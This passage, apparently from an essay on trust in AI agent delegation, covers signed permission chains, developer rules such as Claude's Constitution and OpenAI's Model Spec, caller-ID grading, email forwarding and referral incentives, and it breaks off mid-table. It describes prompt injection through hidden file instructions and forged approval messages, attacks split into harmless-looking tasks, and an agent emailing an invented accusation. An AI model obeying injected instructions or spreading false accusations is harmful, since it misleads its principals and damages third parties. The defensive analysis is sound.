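In Vouchsafe, by contrast, each grant includes a code calculated from the exact text of the statement it endorses, so that statement must already exist. The chain therefore forms from the bottom up. The bookkeeper's agent endorses the purchasing agent's statement, then Ben's agent endorses that endorsement, and so on up to a signer the bank trusts. This prevents Ben's agent from giving the bookkeeper's agent open-ended permission to delegate, but it also means every new helper needs a fresh signature from each party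 higher up the chain.

Tomašev and colleagues propose separate permissions for what an agent may pass on, because it may deserve functional trust for a job without deserving referral trust. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before it delegates. The bookkeeper's agent might be trusted to buy software for Ben, yet still need approval for its choice of purchasing agent.

Tomašev and colleagues find that widely used agent protocols support little of this. They describe MCP, which connects AI models to outside tools, as giving a caller full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to allow reading but not writing. A2A, through which agents find one another and hand over tasks, has no standard place for a chain of signatures. AP2, a payment protocol, has signed mandates that cap what an agent can spend, but it doesn't check whether the work was good. They suggest adding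 tokens based on macaroons or Biscuits. One example would let an agent read a single Google Drive folder and do nothing else. They report no tests of these design proposals.

### Developers' rules for relayed instructions

AI developers apply a similar idea to instructions, but they write it in ordinary language and train their models to follow it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators that build products with Claude, and the users of those products. An operator can give a user as much trust as it has itself, but no more.

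When Claude divides a job among subagents, which may be other copies of Claude, it acts as their operator or user and can give them instructions. Their output is information for Claude to consider, and Claude doesn't have to obey instructions in it. The same goes for documents, search results and messages from agents that work for someone else. If a user shares an email that contains an instruction, Claude should take note of the instruction but decide what to do based on its principals' guidance.

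Suppose the purchasing agent tells Ben's agent, "Ben has approved a limit of $1,000." By this rule, the message is a report of Ben's approval, and it could be false. If Ben's agent treated it as the approval itself, an agent with a $200 limit could raise that limit by claiming that Ben had agreed. Ben's agent should look for the approval in its own conversation with Ben, or ask him.

The rule protects the agent at the top of a team better than those below it. If a hidden instruction in a file deceives the top agent, as in the malware experiment, that agent may pass the instruction to its subagents. They have good reason to obey because the top agent is their principal. So a subagent needs to know where an order originally came from as well as who delivered it.

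Askell and colleagues also ask for less proof when an unverified message asks Claude to be more cautious. In their example, an operator allows Claude to swear, and a later message that claims to come from the operator tells it not to. Claude can comply, because it would stop swearing if an ordinary user asked. If the message asked Claude to drop a restriction instead, Claude would give it only a user's level of trust unless it could verify that the message came from the operator.

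This makes sense because the sender gains no new power by pretending to be the operator. But a request that sounds cautious can still do harm. A false message that Ben had withdrawn the bookkeeper's authority could make her miss a tax deadline. The agent Ash emailed an invented accusation to its whole mailing list because it thought it was protecting people. An agent can usually pause on weak evidence, but it needs stronger evidence to act on a warning, especially if the action affects somebody else.

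OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable system rules, then instructions from developers, then those from users, and finally default guidelines. Messages from tools, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority of their own, so the model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

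The two companies' rules would lead to the same result in most cases. Neither model should send Ben's statements to the bookkeeper just because a forwarded email contains that instruction. OpenAI's rules provide more explicitly for delegation, since Ben could tell his agent to follow the instructions in the bookkeeper's email. He would have to word this carefully, because "do whatever she says" would give her as much authority as he can give his agent, including over matters unrelated to bookkeeping.

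A token check is more reliable than these rules. A bank that compares a $300 request with a $200 limit refuses it every time, but a model may fail to follow its training. OpenAI states that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. Using both the rules and the token check is safer, because the bank can still refuse a payment that someone has persuaded Ben's agent to approve.

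### Standards after the November 2026 meeting

At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, several groups discussed how to identify agents and track what they may do. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that one session covered the difference between a piece of software and a particular running copy of it. The difference matters to Ben because thousands of people might use the same bookkeeping program, and a token that named only the program wouldn't show which copy he had authorised.

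Flanagan adds that knowing which software makes a request reveals little about whether a service should allow it. A service can also confirm that an agent has authority without learning who gave it. For example, a shop needs to know that someone will pay for the software, but may not need to know that the customer is Ben.

The proposals are at an early stage. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026), Flanagan describes two independent proposals, both named AAuth. Dick Hardt's has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. A third project, AIMS, describes how to combine existing standards. Its supporters argue in IDPro's *Assembly Required* that agents are a kind of workload (a running program that has to identify itself to other programs), and that the existing standards for workloads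 should be combined rather than replaced.

An IETF working group has taken up AIMS, which began as a personal draft, but that doesn't make it a standard. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) gives a similar warning about the many proposals that the OAuth group discussed in the autumn.

Combining existing parts may well be enough inside one company, where a single administrator can decide which keys to trust. It is harder between companies because, as *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* points out, when an agent from one organisation calls on another, the two usually have no prior agreement covering it. The second organisation can check that every grant in the chain is narrower than the last, but it must first decide whether the original signer had any authority to give. The bank could skip this step because it already knew Ben.

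Other work concerns what happens after something goes wrong. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a session on holding agents accountable when they act for users across several services. The IETF declined the request in July, but an AUDIT session took place at the November meeting. A May draft, *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), describes records that would let an investigator reconstruct every step from a user's intent to the final action.

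Such records could reveal a lot about the user. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A full record of the person's intent would contain all of this, though the airline needs almost none of it. A chain could instead carry only the permission to book a flight below a certain price, with the reasons stored on the user's own device.

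### What a valid chain leaves unproved

Suppose every check succeeds. The purchasing agent spends $180 on 11 December, the bank has received no withdrawal of authority, and all the signatures are genuine. The software might still be useless to Ben. His grant showed that his agent was allowed to spend the money, but not that the purchase was sensible.

A valid chain also doesn't make the bookkeeper honest. Permission to read Ben's March statements limits what she can see, but once she has read them, no token can stop her from selling what she learned. Kuri notes that a signature proves who made a statement, not that the statement is true. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose, Ben's agent might receive a signed report from the bookkeeper's agent that gives the purchasing agent's work a quality score of 0.87. The signature would prove that the bookkeeper's agent gave that score,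 but Ben's agent would still need referral trust in the bookkeeper's agent to know how much to rely on it.

A series of permitted actions can also produce a result nobody would have approved. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an attacker can split a harmful plan into tasks that look harmless. One agent might look up when Ben is away, another might find his address, and a third might book a van. Each would stay within its authority, and none would see the whole plan.

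The principal's intention can also get lost in a chain. Ben asks his agent to "sort out the accounts before the deadline", his agent asks the bookkeeper's agent for "complete accounts by Friday", and the purchasing agent pays for an express service that Ben would have thought a waste of money. Tomašev and colleagues compare these agents to unthinking routers, because each carries out any request that breaks no rule. The researchers want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous.

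An outsider can also replace the intention altogether. *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent* takes its example from *Hamlet*. Two courtiers carry a sealed letter from the king of Denmark to the king of England, unaware that Hamlet has replaced it with one that orders their own deaths. In the play, Hamlet closes the new letter with his late father's signet, which matches the Danish seal. The English king couldn't have discovered the forgery by examining the seal. He would have had to ask the Danish king by a route Hamlet didn't control.

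Somebody has to decide when Ben's agent should ask him for approval. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points in a long chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and get new authority from the person at the top. They also warn that people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading. Ben's agent might therefore fetch the March statements without asking but check with him before it pays a new supplier, since he can't easily get that money back.

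## What should an introduction say?

A signed grant shows Ben's bank exactly what he has permitted, but most introductions are much vaguer. "You should meet this bookkeeper" might rest on three years of good bookkeeping or on one friendly message, and Ben's agent can't tell which from the sentence alone. Telephone companies in the United States already make this kind of distinction, because a company that puts a call on the network has to state how much it knows about the caller.

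### Grades A, B and C

Fraudsters often "spoof" caller ID by making a call appear to come from someone else's number. STIR/SHAKEN is a set of technical standards meant to prevent this. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone companies, required most of them to adopt it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. The company that first puts a call on the network signs a short record containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

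The table gives the three grades, as the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) describes them.

| Grade | Does the signing company know its customer? | Has it verified the customer's link to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No, for example because the call came from abroad | No |

An A grade is a vouch for identity, and a C grade is close to a forward. No grade is a vouch for honesty, because a scammer who rents a number under their own name can properly receive an A.

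### The false Biden calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden and knew nothing about the calls. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged them. He hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of Life Corporation, a customer of the phone company Lingo Telecom. Lingo put 3,978 of the calls on the network and gave them all an A, the highest level of caller ID attestation.

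Lingo had never verified the number. It relied on a one-page form from July 2021 that it had drafted itself. On that form, Life ticked a box to certify that it would identify its customers and that it had a verified link to the numbers they used. According to the FCC settlement, *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo also relied on its past research into Life and on 16 years of Life's calling patterns.

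None of this was evidence about the number. Lingo's long experience with Life might justify functional trust in Life as a customer, but the form required referral trust in Life as a judge of its own customers. The FCC found that Lingo had no credible basis for believing that Life checked anything. A grade of B would have been accurate, because Lingo knew Life but had not verified Life's right to use the number. By choosing A, Lingo made its own claim about each call on the basis of Life's general promise.

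The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024 and agreed to give an A only when it had supplied the caller's number itself. This rule is easy to check, but it denies an A to honest customers who got their numbers from another company.

### How much is an A worth?

TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports figures from hundreds of phone companies that use its software. Only about half of the calls they received carried any signature. The table shows how common each grade was and how many calls with that grade were robocalls.

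| Grade | Share of all calls | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

Robocalls were almost five times as common among calls graded C as among those graded A, so the grades contain information. But far more calls were graded A. Multiplying the two columns shows that about 39% of the graded robocalls had an A, compared with about 72% of the other graded calls. An A therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in favour of the call not being a robocall, by the odds rule. This is much weaker evidence than a vouch from Ana's agent, which had a ratio of 4.

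The ratio is an average over careful and careless companies. The ten companies with the highest proportions of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed, about the same share as companies in general. A recipient therefore can't spot a bad signer by how often it gives an A, and has to consider who signed the call as well as the grade.

Robocalls can be legal, so these figures don't measure fraud. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) collects figures from several companies and trade groups on calls that were clearly improper. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and found that more than half had an A or a B. Transaction Network Services, which sells call-identification services, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Nobody can have a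 right to use such a number, so an A is always wrong. Some of the largest carriers had given an A to about 8% of these calls, and smaller carriers to 57%. Both organisations want the FCC to change its rules, but whatever their motives, an A on an invalid number is hard to justify.

A low grade can harm honest callers too. Convo, which relays calls for deaf people, told the FCC it feared that its users' calls might receive a C and that phone companies would then block them. A C means that the signing company doesn't know the caller, so a recipient that treats it as an accusation is confusing uncertainty with distrust.

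### Tighter rules for grades

The FCC has been making it harder for a company to vouch without knowledge. According to tlp.law's *FCC Publishes 3rd Party Caller ID Authentication Rules in Fed. Reg* (2025), a rule that took effect on 18 September 2025 clarified that a phone company can hire another firm to sign its calls, but must choose each grade itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate. The recipient can then see whose judgement it is relying on.

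In May 2026 the FCC proposed to write the three grades into its own rules and specify what counts as verifying a number. A company could give an A if it had assigned the number to the customer, or if the customer presented a certificate from the company that had. A general promise like Life's would not be enough. The FCC also proposed to ban companies from selling better grades or lowering a customer's grade as punishment.

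The proposals would prohibit grades that are deliberately too low as well as grades that are too high. The firm ZipDX had told the FCC that some companies may understate what they know so that their calls attract less scrutiny. An introducer might likewise claim not to know a subject that it has good reason to distrust.

*Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the FCC also voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers. Such a ban may reduce the number of dishonest callers, but it doesn't make anyone's grades more accurate.

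### What email forwarders could report

Honest forwarding can make a genuine email look forged. Suppose the bookkeeper emails Ana, and Ana's mail server forwards the message to Ben's. Ben's server uses a test called SPF to check whether the message came from a server that the bookkeeper's domain has approved. The test fails because the message now comes from Ana's server. Ben's server also uses DKIM to check the domain's signature on the message, and this test fails too if Ana's system has changed the signed text, for example by adding a footer. A third standard, DMARC, requires at least one of these tests to succeed for the domain in the sender's address, so Ben's server may reject a message that was valid when Ana received it.

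ARC, the Authenticated Received Chain, was an attempt to solve this. The IETF's *RFC 8617 on The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol* (2019) made it an experimental standard that July. With ARC, Ana's server could record that the message had passed its checks on arrival, sign the record and send it with the message. Any later forwarder could add its own signed record.

Ben's server could confirm that Ana's server had written the record and that nobody had altered it since. But a dishonest forwarder could invent an email from the bookkeeper, record that it had passed every check, and sign that record with an equally valid signature. So Ben's server still needed referral trust in Ana's. Adams and Levine (2026) summarize the lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust" in *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*.

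This was manageable within one organisation, whose servers already trusted one another. Across the internet, each recipient would have had to judge thousands of forwarders, and nobody succeeded in building a reputation system for them. Recipients that used ARC mostly kept lists of forwarders they trusted. Adams and Levine warn that this gave attackers a reason to launder credibility by sending their mail through a trusted but lax forwarder.

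ARC also could not show recipients what a forwarder had changed in a message, only that it had changed something. An AI agent can avoid this problem by attaching the original message, unaltered, below its own summary.

The IETF is now retiring ARC. Potaroo's *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc) Internet Drafts* lists the draft that would retire it, and the group responsible reconvened solely to do this, with a target of November 2026. Not everyone thought ARC had failed. Seth (2026) wrote in a mailing-list discussion of the plan that he had seen evidence of strong adoption. His account and Adams and Levine's could both be right, since many servers may add ARC records that few recipients have reason to believe.

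The proposed successor, DKIM2, was still in development when Adams and Levine wrote their draft in April. It would keep ARC's idea of signed reports from forwarders and make each message's signature cover where it came from and where it was going. This would stop an attacker from sending copies of one validly signed message to thousands of other people. Introductions need the same protection. If Ana's agent writes Ben a reference for the bookkeeper without naming Ben as the recipient, the bookkeeper can show it to anyone, for any kind of work.

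### Praise, silence and the law

The phone and email systems deal with introducers that know too little, while courts have considered introducers that knew something bad and left it out.

In 2001, a group of anaesthetists in Louisiana dismissed their colleague Robert Berry because he came to work impaired. They told him in a letter that his condition put patients at significant risk. A few months later, two of them wrote references that called him excellent and did not mention the dismissal. Kadlec, a hospital in Washington State, also sent a detailed questionnaire about him to Lakeview, the hospital where he had worked. Lakeview replied with a short letter that gave little more than his field and his dates on the staff (*Kadlec Medical Center v. Lakeview Anesthesia Associates*).

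Kadlec let Berry work there. In 2002 a patient in his care was left in a permanent vegetative state after a routine operation, and Kadlec settled her family's claim for $7.5 million. It then sued the doctors and Lakeview to recover its losses.

A jury found against both the doctors and the hospital, Lakeview, but in 2008 a federal appeals court treated them differently. The doctors had been free to write nothing. Once they chose to recommend Berry, they had a duty not to mislead the reader, and it was misleading to praise him without mentioning why they had dismissed him. Lakeview's letter had not praised him, and the court did not consider it misleading. The court held that Louisiana law gave the hospital no general duty to volunteer what it knew, but added that Lakeview might have had an ethical duty to say more.

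The California Supreme Court had drawn a similar line in 1997, in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*. A 13-year-old girl said that a vice-principal had molested her at school. Officials at his previous school districts had recommended him warmly, although they allegedly knew of earlier complaints of sexual misconduct. The court ruled that her case could go ahead if these allegations were true. The officials could have disclosed what they knew or confirmed only basic facts about his employment, but they could not give unreserved praise that hid the danger.

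Kadlec had received the references itself and sued over its financial losses. Randi W. had never seen the letters in her case, but the court let her sue their writers because the letters created a substantial and foreseeable risk of physical injury. If Ana's agent gave the bookkeeper a misleading reference, Ben would be in a position like Kadlec's. If the bookkeeper's mistakes cost his employees wages, the rule in *Randi W.* would not help them, because it covers only physical harm.

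These rules make a bare factual letter safer for its writer than an honest warning, which might lead to a defamation claim, so recipients have to interpret what a letter leaves out. Suppose 95% of doctors are safe to employ, and a hospital replies with dates alone for 10% of safe doctors and 90% of unsafe ones. Such a reply lowers the chance that a doctor is safe from 95% to 68%. If the hospital sends the same bare letter for everybody, the chance stays at 95%. Ben's agent could find out whether an introducer withholds this information about everybody or only some people by asking, "Do you answer this question about other people?"

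Ana's agent should therefore say explicitly when it isn't vouching for the sender. If it writes, "I am passing this on and have no opinion about the sender", Ben's agent won't mistake the forward for an endorsement. But that sentence would be a lie if Ana's agent knew that the bookkeeper had stolen from a client. In that case, Ana's agent should disclose the theft if it is allowed to, or else refuse to pass the message on.

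### What the recipient needs to know

These cases suggest that an honest introduction should, first of all, separate what the introducer saw, what it checked and what it only heard. Lingo's A failed because it presented something it had heard as something it had checked. PGP signatures had a similar weakness because they didn't show how carefully the signer had checked.

The table lists the other details, and how Ben's agent could be misled without them.

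| Detail | What could go wrong if the introducer omits it |
|---|---|
| The work that the evidence covers | Ben's agent takes good household accounts as evidence of skill with a company payroll. |
| When the introducer learned each fact | Ben's agent relies on an old assurance, as Lingo did with a form that was two and a half years old. |
| Who introduced the subject to the introducer | Ben's agent counts two introducers who both relied on Carlos as two opinions. |
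| Who asked for the introduction | Ben's agent doesn't realise that the bookkeeper may have tried other introducers first. |
| Any payment or favour | Ben's agent treats a paid recommendation like an unpaid one. |
| Anything known against the subject | Ben's agent hears only praise, as Kadlec did from Berry's former colleagues. |
| The intended recipient | The bookkeeper shows a reference written for Ben to strangers. |

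Payment matters even if the introducer believes what it says. Suppose a reward makes Ana's agent less strict, so that it now vouches for 90% of reliable bookkeepers and 60% of unreliable ones. The likelihood ratio of its vouch falls from 4 to 1.5, so a vouch raises the chance that a bookkeeper is reliable from 50% to 60%, instead of to 80%. If Ben's agent knows about the reward, it can allow for this. Otherwise it will trust the bookkeeper too much. Disclosing the reward doesn't make the introducer more careful, though penalties for bad vouches might.

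Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, propose a similar record for actions an agent takes at another organisation. It would name who issued each piece of evidence, which action it concerns and who is meant to rely on it. Later statements could withdraw or challenge earlier ones without erasing them, and the record would show where evidence was missing. Li and Xia have not tested the design. They usefully distinguish evidence that is authentic from evidence that is sufficient for a decision. A genuine statement that the bookkeeper filed three returns on time might be enough for Ben to meet her, but not for him to give her control of his company's payroll.

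A company's own log is weak evidence for an outsider, because the company controls both the claim and the proof. The same applies to a bookkeeper who supplies her own references. An introduction is more useful if it mentions at least one thing that Ben's agent can check without going through her or Ana, such as her entry in a public register of qualified bookkeepers.

### Asking both sides first

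Before Ana's agent shares any of this, it should find out whether both sides want the introduction. It could ask Ben's agent, "Would Ben like to hear from a bookkeeper who has worked for Ana?" If so, it could ask the bookkeeper which facts about her it may share, and then put the two in touch. If not, it could tell the bookkeeper's agent that it can't help, so that she doesn't learn Ben turned her down.

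Whom the agent asks first matters because the question can reveal information about the other person. In this example the bookkeeper's agent already knew that Ben was looking. If it had not, and Ana's agent had asked the bookkeeper first, the bookkeeper would have learned about Ben's search even if he didn't want her to. An agent that suggests introductions unprompted should therefore begin with a description that identifies neither side.

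The bookkeeper should be able to stop Ana's agent from sharing her private details, but not to edit its opinion of her. If she could remove every criticism, the reference would be worth little more than her own advertisement. If she refuses to let the agent mention something important, it can decline to vouch for her.

Agreement also shows only that both sides want to talk, and a fraudster will always agree. Ben's agreeing to talk to the bookkeeper doesn't permit anyone to send her his bank statements. She would need a separate grant for those.

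Asking first takes time, and Ben's agent has to handle an extra message even when it declines. This may not be worthwhile if the introduction is routine and Ben has already said what he wants. He could tell Ana's agent in advance that he is willing to hear from any bookkeeper who has worked for her for at least a year. Her agent could then introduce those bookkeepers without asking each time, until he has found one.

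### Full provenance or privacy?

Some of the details that would help Ben's agent are about other people. To explain how Ana found the bookkeeper, her agent might have to reveal that Carlos was a client, and perhaps that he needed help with a tax debt. According to *Trust Model*, the prototype hermes-introducer gives each introduction its own chat room, so the people who meet there can't read the introducer's earlier conversations with either of them. The separate room prevents accidental leaks, but the introducer still has to decide what to write in it.

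Efforts to stop robocalls have produced the same conflict on a larger scale. Bode (2026), in *shaken/stir*, criticises an FCC plan that would make phone companies collect the name, address, government ID number and an alternative phone number of every new or renewing customer. Sixteen groups objected that it would seriously weaken privacy. Such records might have helped identify a caller like Kramer sooner, but they would also cover people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone hiding from a violent partner.

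STIR/SHAKEN offers a compromise in which the grade and the signing company's name travel with the call, while the company keeps the customer's identity and investigators can ask for it later. After the false Biden calls, investigators traced the signature to Lingo, Lingo named Life, and Life's answers led to Kramer. This took less than three weeks, but the primary was over by then. Information that the introducer keeps helps establish who was responsible, but it doesn't help the recipient decide whom to believe at the time.

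Ana's agent could likewise write that a client had recommended the bookkeeper, without naming Carlos. Ben's agent could then treat the recommendation as second-hand, but would not notice if another introducer had also relied on Carlos. To prevent double counting, Carlos could attach a random code to his recommendation and ask everyone who passes it on to include the code. If two introductions contained the same code, Ben's agent would know that both relied on the same person's opinion without learning whose it was. This works only if introducers are honest, because a dishonest one could remove or replace the code.

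If the introducer has to leave something out, it should say so. Being told "I can't tell you who recommended her" gives Ben's agent a reason to ask for other evidence. If the introduction never mentioned a recommendation, the agent wouldn't know from it that anything was missing.

### The bookkeeper's introduction, written twice

Ben runs a small company and wants somebody to handle its payroll as well as his own accounts. A careless agent might write:

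> Ben, meet the best bookkeeper in town! She is completely reliable, her clients love her, and she can take over your payroll straight away.

Ben's agent can't tell that the claims about other clients and payroll came from the bookkeeper herself. It also can't tell that Ana's agent knows only her household work, or that Ana stands to gain if Ben hires her. A better introduction would be:

> I am writing this on 5 December 2026 for Ben's agent only. The bookkeeper's agent asked me for this introduction, and the bookkeeper and Ben have both agreed to it. She has kept Ana's household accounts since March 2023. Today I checked the receipts for Ana's last three tax returns, and all three were on time. I have not checked the figures in the returns. The bookkeeper's agent says she also runs payrolls for small companies, but I have no other evidence of this. Another client recommended her to Ana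 in 2023 and does not want to be named. I know of no complaints against her, but I have asked only Ana. If Ben hires her, Ana will get $50 off her next bill. The bookkeeper's agent used the same cryptographic key as in our earlier dealings, but I don't know whether the agent is allowed to agree a fee for her.

This version is less enthusiastic but more useful to Ben's agent. The agent has good evidence that the bookkeeper meets deadlines and some evidence that it is dealing with her real agent. It has only her word that she can run a payroll, and no evidence that her agent is allowed to agree a fee. Ben's agent could ask to speak to a company whose payroll she runs, and ask her to confirm the fee herself.

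If Ana's agent had never dealt with the bookkeeper, it could not honestly fill in most of these details. It could still forward the bookkeeper's message and add, "I don't know this sender and have checked nothing."

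## Do rewards and penalties make introducers more careful?

In the better of the two introductions, Ana gets $50 off her next bill if Ben hires the bookkeeper. She keeps the discount even if the bookkeeper ruins his payroll, so the discount gives neither her nor her agent a reason to check anything.

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman (1982) distinguished between go-betweens by what they lose if they are wrong. An adviser loses only credibility, while a guarantor loses money or other resources. His example of an adviser is a farmer's neighbour. When the farmer's hay baler broke with rain on the way, the neighbour persuaded a second farmer, who had never met the first, to bale the hay. His example of a guarantor is Hambros, a London merchant bank. A Norwegian shipowner phoned Hambros because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship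 without £200,000. Within minutes, Hambros had a Dutch bank pay the yard. If the shipowner had defaulted, Hambros would have owed the money.

Coleman treats trust as a bet, which is worth making if

p / (1 − p) > L / G

where p is the chance that the other party is trustworthy, L is the loss if they aren't and G is the gain if they are. Suppose Ben would gain $500 from a good bookkeeper and lose $3,000 through a bad one. He needs odds better than 6 to 1, or a chance of about 86%, so a vouch that raises the chance to 80% isn't enough. If Ana promises to cover $2,000 of any loss, Ben risks only $1,000 and needs a chance of just 67%.

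The promise doesn't make the bookkeeper any better, though. If the chance is 80%, Ana will pay out $400 on average, and hiring the bookkeeper is still a bad bet for her and Ben together. A guarantee helps them both only if Ana knows more than Ben does or can get better work out of the bookkeeper. If she accepts the risk in return for her $50 discount, she presumably thinks the chance of failure is below 2.5%, which is useful for Ben to know. Two field experiments tested whether people who make referrals have this kind of knowledge or influence.

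### Choosing borrowers or pressing them to repay

*Referrals* (Bryan, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) reports an experiment with Opportunity Finance, a consumer lender in South Africa. From February 2008 to July 2009, the lender gave 4,408 borrowers a card to pass to a friend who might want a loan. It randomly promised some borrowers 100 rand (about $12) if it approved the friend's loan, and promised the others the same amount if the friend repaid on time. Only the second group had a reason to look for a friend who would repay.

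After approving a friend's loan, the lender phoned the referrer and, for a surprise half of each group, changed the terms. In the first group, these referrers would get another 100 rand if the friend repaid. In the second, they got their bonus immediately, so they no longer had a financial reason to care about repayment. It was too late to choose a different friend, so any effect of the new terms had to come from what the referrers did next. The table shows the share of loans that the lender eventually wrote off.

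| | Referrer chose a friend to earn a bonus for approval | Referrer chose a friend to earn a bonus for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus at stake during the loan | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Bonus for repayment at stake during the loan | 4.7% | 9.2% |

Promising referrers 100 rand if their friend repaid the loan cut write-offs by about 10 percentage points. Referrers could have achieved far less by handing the 100 rand to their friends, so Bryan and colleagues attribute at least part of the effect to social pressure. They don't claim that everyone was better off, because the pressure may have been excessive.

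Rewarding referrers for choosing well had no clear benefit. Write-offs were about 4 points higher when referrers were rewarded, but with only 239 loans, the true effect could plausibly range from 4 points lower to 12 points higher. These referrers seem to have tried to choose well, since they recommended fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow churchgoers. Their knowledge may have added little to the credit scores the lender already used.

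### Paying for a good recruit

Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, isolated the effect of rewards on whom people choose to refer. They paid 561 men in Kolkata to solve logic puzzles, then offered each man more money to bring a friend or relative who would be good at them. Some were offered a fixed 60, 80 or 110 rupees. Others were offered 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50 rupees that depended on the recruit's score. Before the recruit started, the researchers told both men that the referrer would get the full bonus whatever the recruit scored, so the referrer had no reason to press or pay the recruit to do well.

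The larger bonus made men about 8 percentage points more likely to bring a co-worker and 7 points less likely to bring a relative. It did not improve recruits' scores on average, but only raised them when the referrers were good at the puzzles themselves. With the larger bonus, a referrer who had scored one standard deviation higher brought a recruit who scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher, compared with a difference close to zero under fixed pay.

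Although the weaker puzzle-solvers changed whom they brought, only the stronger ones could predict how well their recruits would do. The stronger solvers' advantage remained after Beaman and Magruder controlled for the recruits' age, education, occupation and results on two standard tests. Some referrers therefore know things that a CV doesn't show, but they may need a reason to use that knowledge to help the employer instead of a relative.

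### Can an AI introducer do either?

The South African result is discouraging for introductions by AI agents, because the improvement came from pressure between people who knew each other. Ana's agent doesn't know the bookkeeper socially or work with her, so it can't apply that kind of pressure. It has some influence over her if she wants more introductions, but none if she plans to take Ben's money and disappear.

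An agent could have a different kind of leverage over her by controlling the payment. *Professionals of trust*, by Lie-Panis, André and Miton, presents a mathematical model in which buyers can purchase through an intermediary, which may pay to monitor the supplier. A monitored supplier gets the money only if the work is good, so it always does good work. The intermediary monitors if it cares enough about future business, which it loses after one bad sale.

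Lie-Panis and colleagues find that intermediaries become more reliable as they become fewer, because each handles more sales and has more to lose. At one setting of their model, 22% of suppliers who sold directly would deliver good work. Buyers need at least 25% to break even, so they would stop buying. With one intermediary for every four suppliers, 63% of intermediaries would monitor suppliers, and trade would continue, although suppliers would pay a commission.

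This suggests that a large introduction service has more reason to be careful than an agent that makes one introduction a year. But buyers in the model discover bad work after every sale. Fairfield Greenwich had hundreds of millions of dollars in fees to lose, and Madoff's fraud still went undiscovered for years.

The Kolkata result suggests testing an AI introducer's judgement before rewarding it for results. If its vouches don't predict who will do well, a bonus may change whom it recommends without improving the recommendations. A language model also has no use for money, so the bonus has to work through Ana, who can give her agent stricter instructions or replace it, or through a developer who trains the model on how its introductions turned out.

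### References backed by money

In *TrustDavis*, DeFigueiredo and Barr propose a reputation system for online trade in which references work as insurance. Whoever gives a reference agrees to pay, up to a limit, if the trader they vouch for cheats. Even someone who doesn't buy this cover can learn from its price. If Ana asks $40 to guarantee $2,000, she probably puts the chance of failure at no more than 2%. If she asks $400, she may think it is as high as 20%.

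DeFigueiredo and Barr report that an honest participant can limit the losses from any group of colluding cheats. If Ana caps her total guarantee for each of three people at $2,000, she can't lose more than $6,000, even if all three work together. Guarantees can also form a chain. If Ana knows the bookkeeper only through Carlos, she can ask Carlos for a guarantee before she gives one to Ben. Ben would then claim from Ana, and Ana from Carlos, so nobody would have to collect money from a stranger.

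Introduction-based routing, a design for computer networks, penalises introducers without using money. A computer can connect to a stranger only through an introducer that is already connected to both. If the stranger misbehaves, the computer that accepted the introduction lowers its ratings of both the stranger and the introducer, and may refuse the introducer's next introduction. Each computer keeps its own ratings, so no network-wide score is needed. But one computer's bad experience with an introducer doesn't necessarily warn the others, so a careless introducer can move on to computers that haven't had one.

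### Passing a penalty back along a chain

Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, present RepuLink, which passes penalties back to everyone who endorsed the subject, directly or indirectly. An endorser k steps back from the subject loses

γ^k × (the endorsement weights along the chain, multiplied together) × (1 − e^(−βN))

where N is the total negative feedback about the subject, β sets how quickly the penalty rises with N, and γ is a discount for each step. Each party's endorsement weights add up to about 1.

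Suppose Carlos's agent endorses only Ana's agent, which endorses only the bookkeeper. Ben gives the bookkeeper the worst possible rating, −10, so N is 10. If β is 0.1, the last factor is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. If γ is 0.5, Ana's agent loses 0.5 × 0.63, or 0.32, and Carlos's agent loses 0.5² × 0.63, or 0.16. The table also shows what happens if Ana's agent has endorsed ten parties equally.

| Penalty for | Ana's agent endorses one party | Ana's agent endorses ten |
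|---|---|---|
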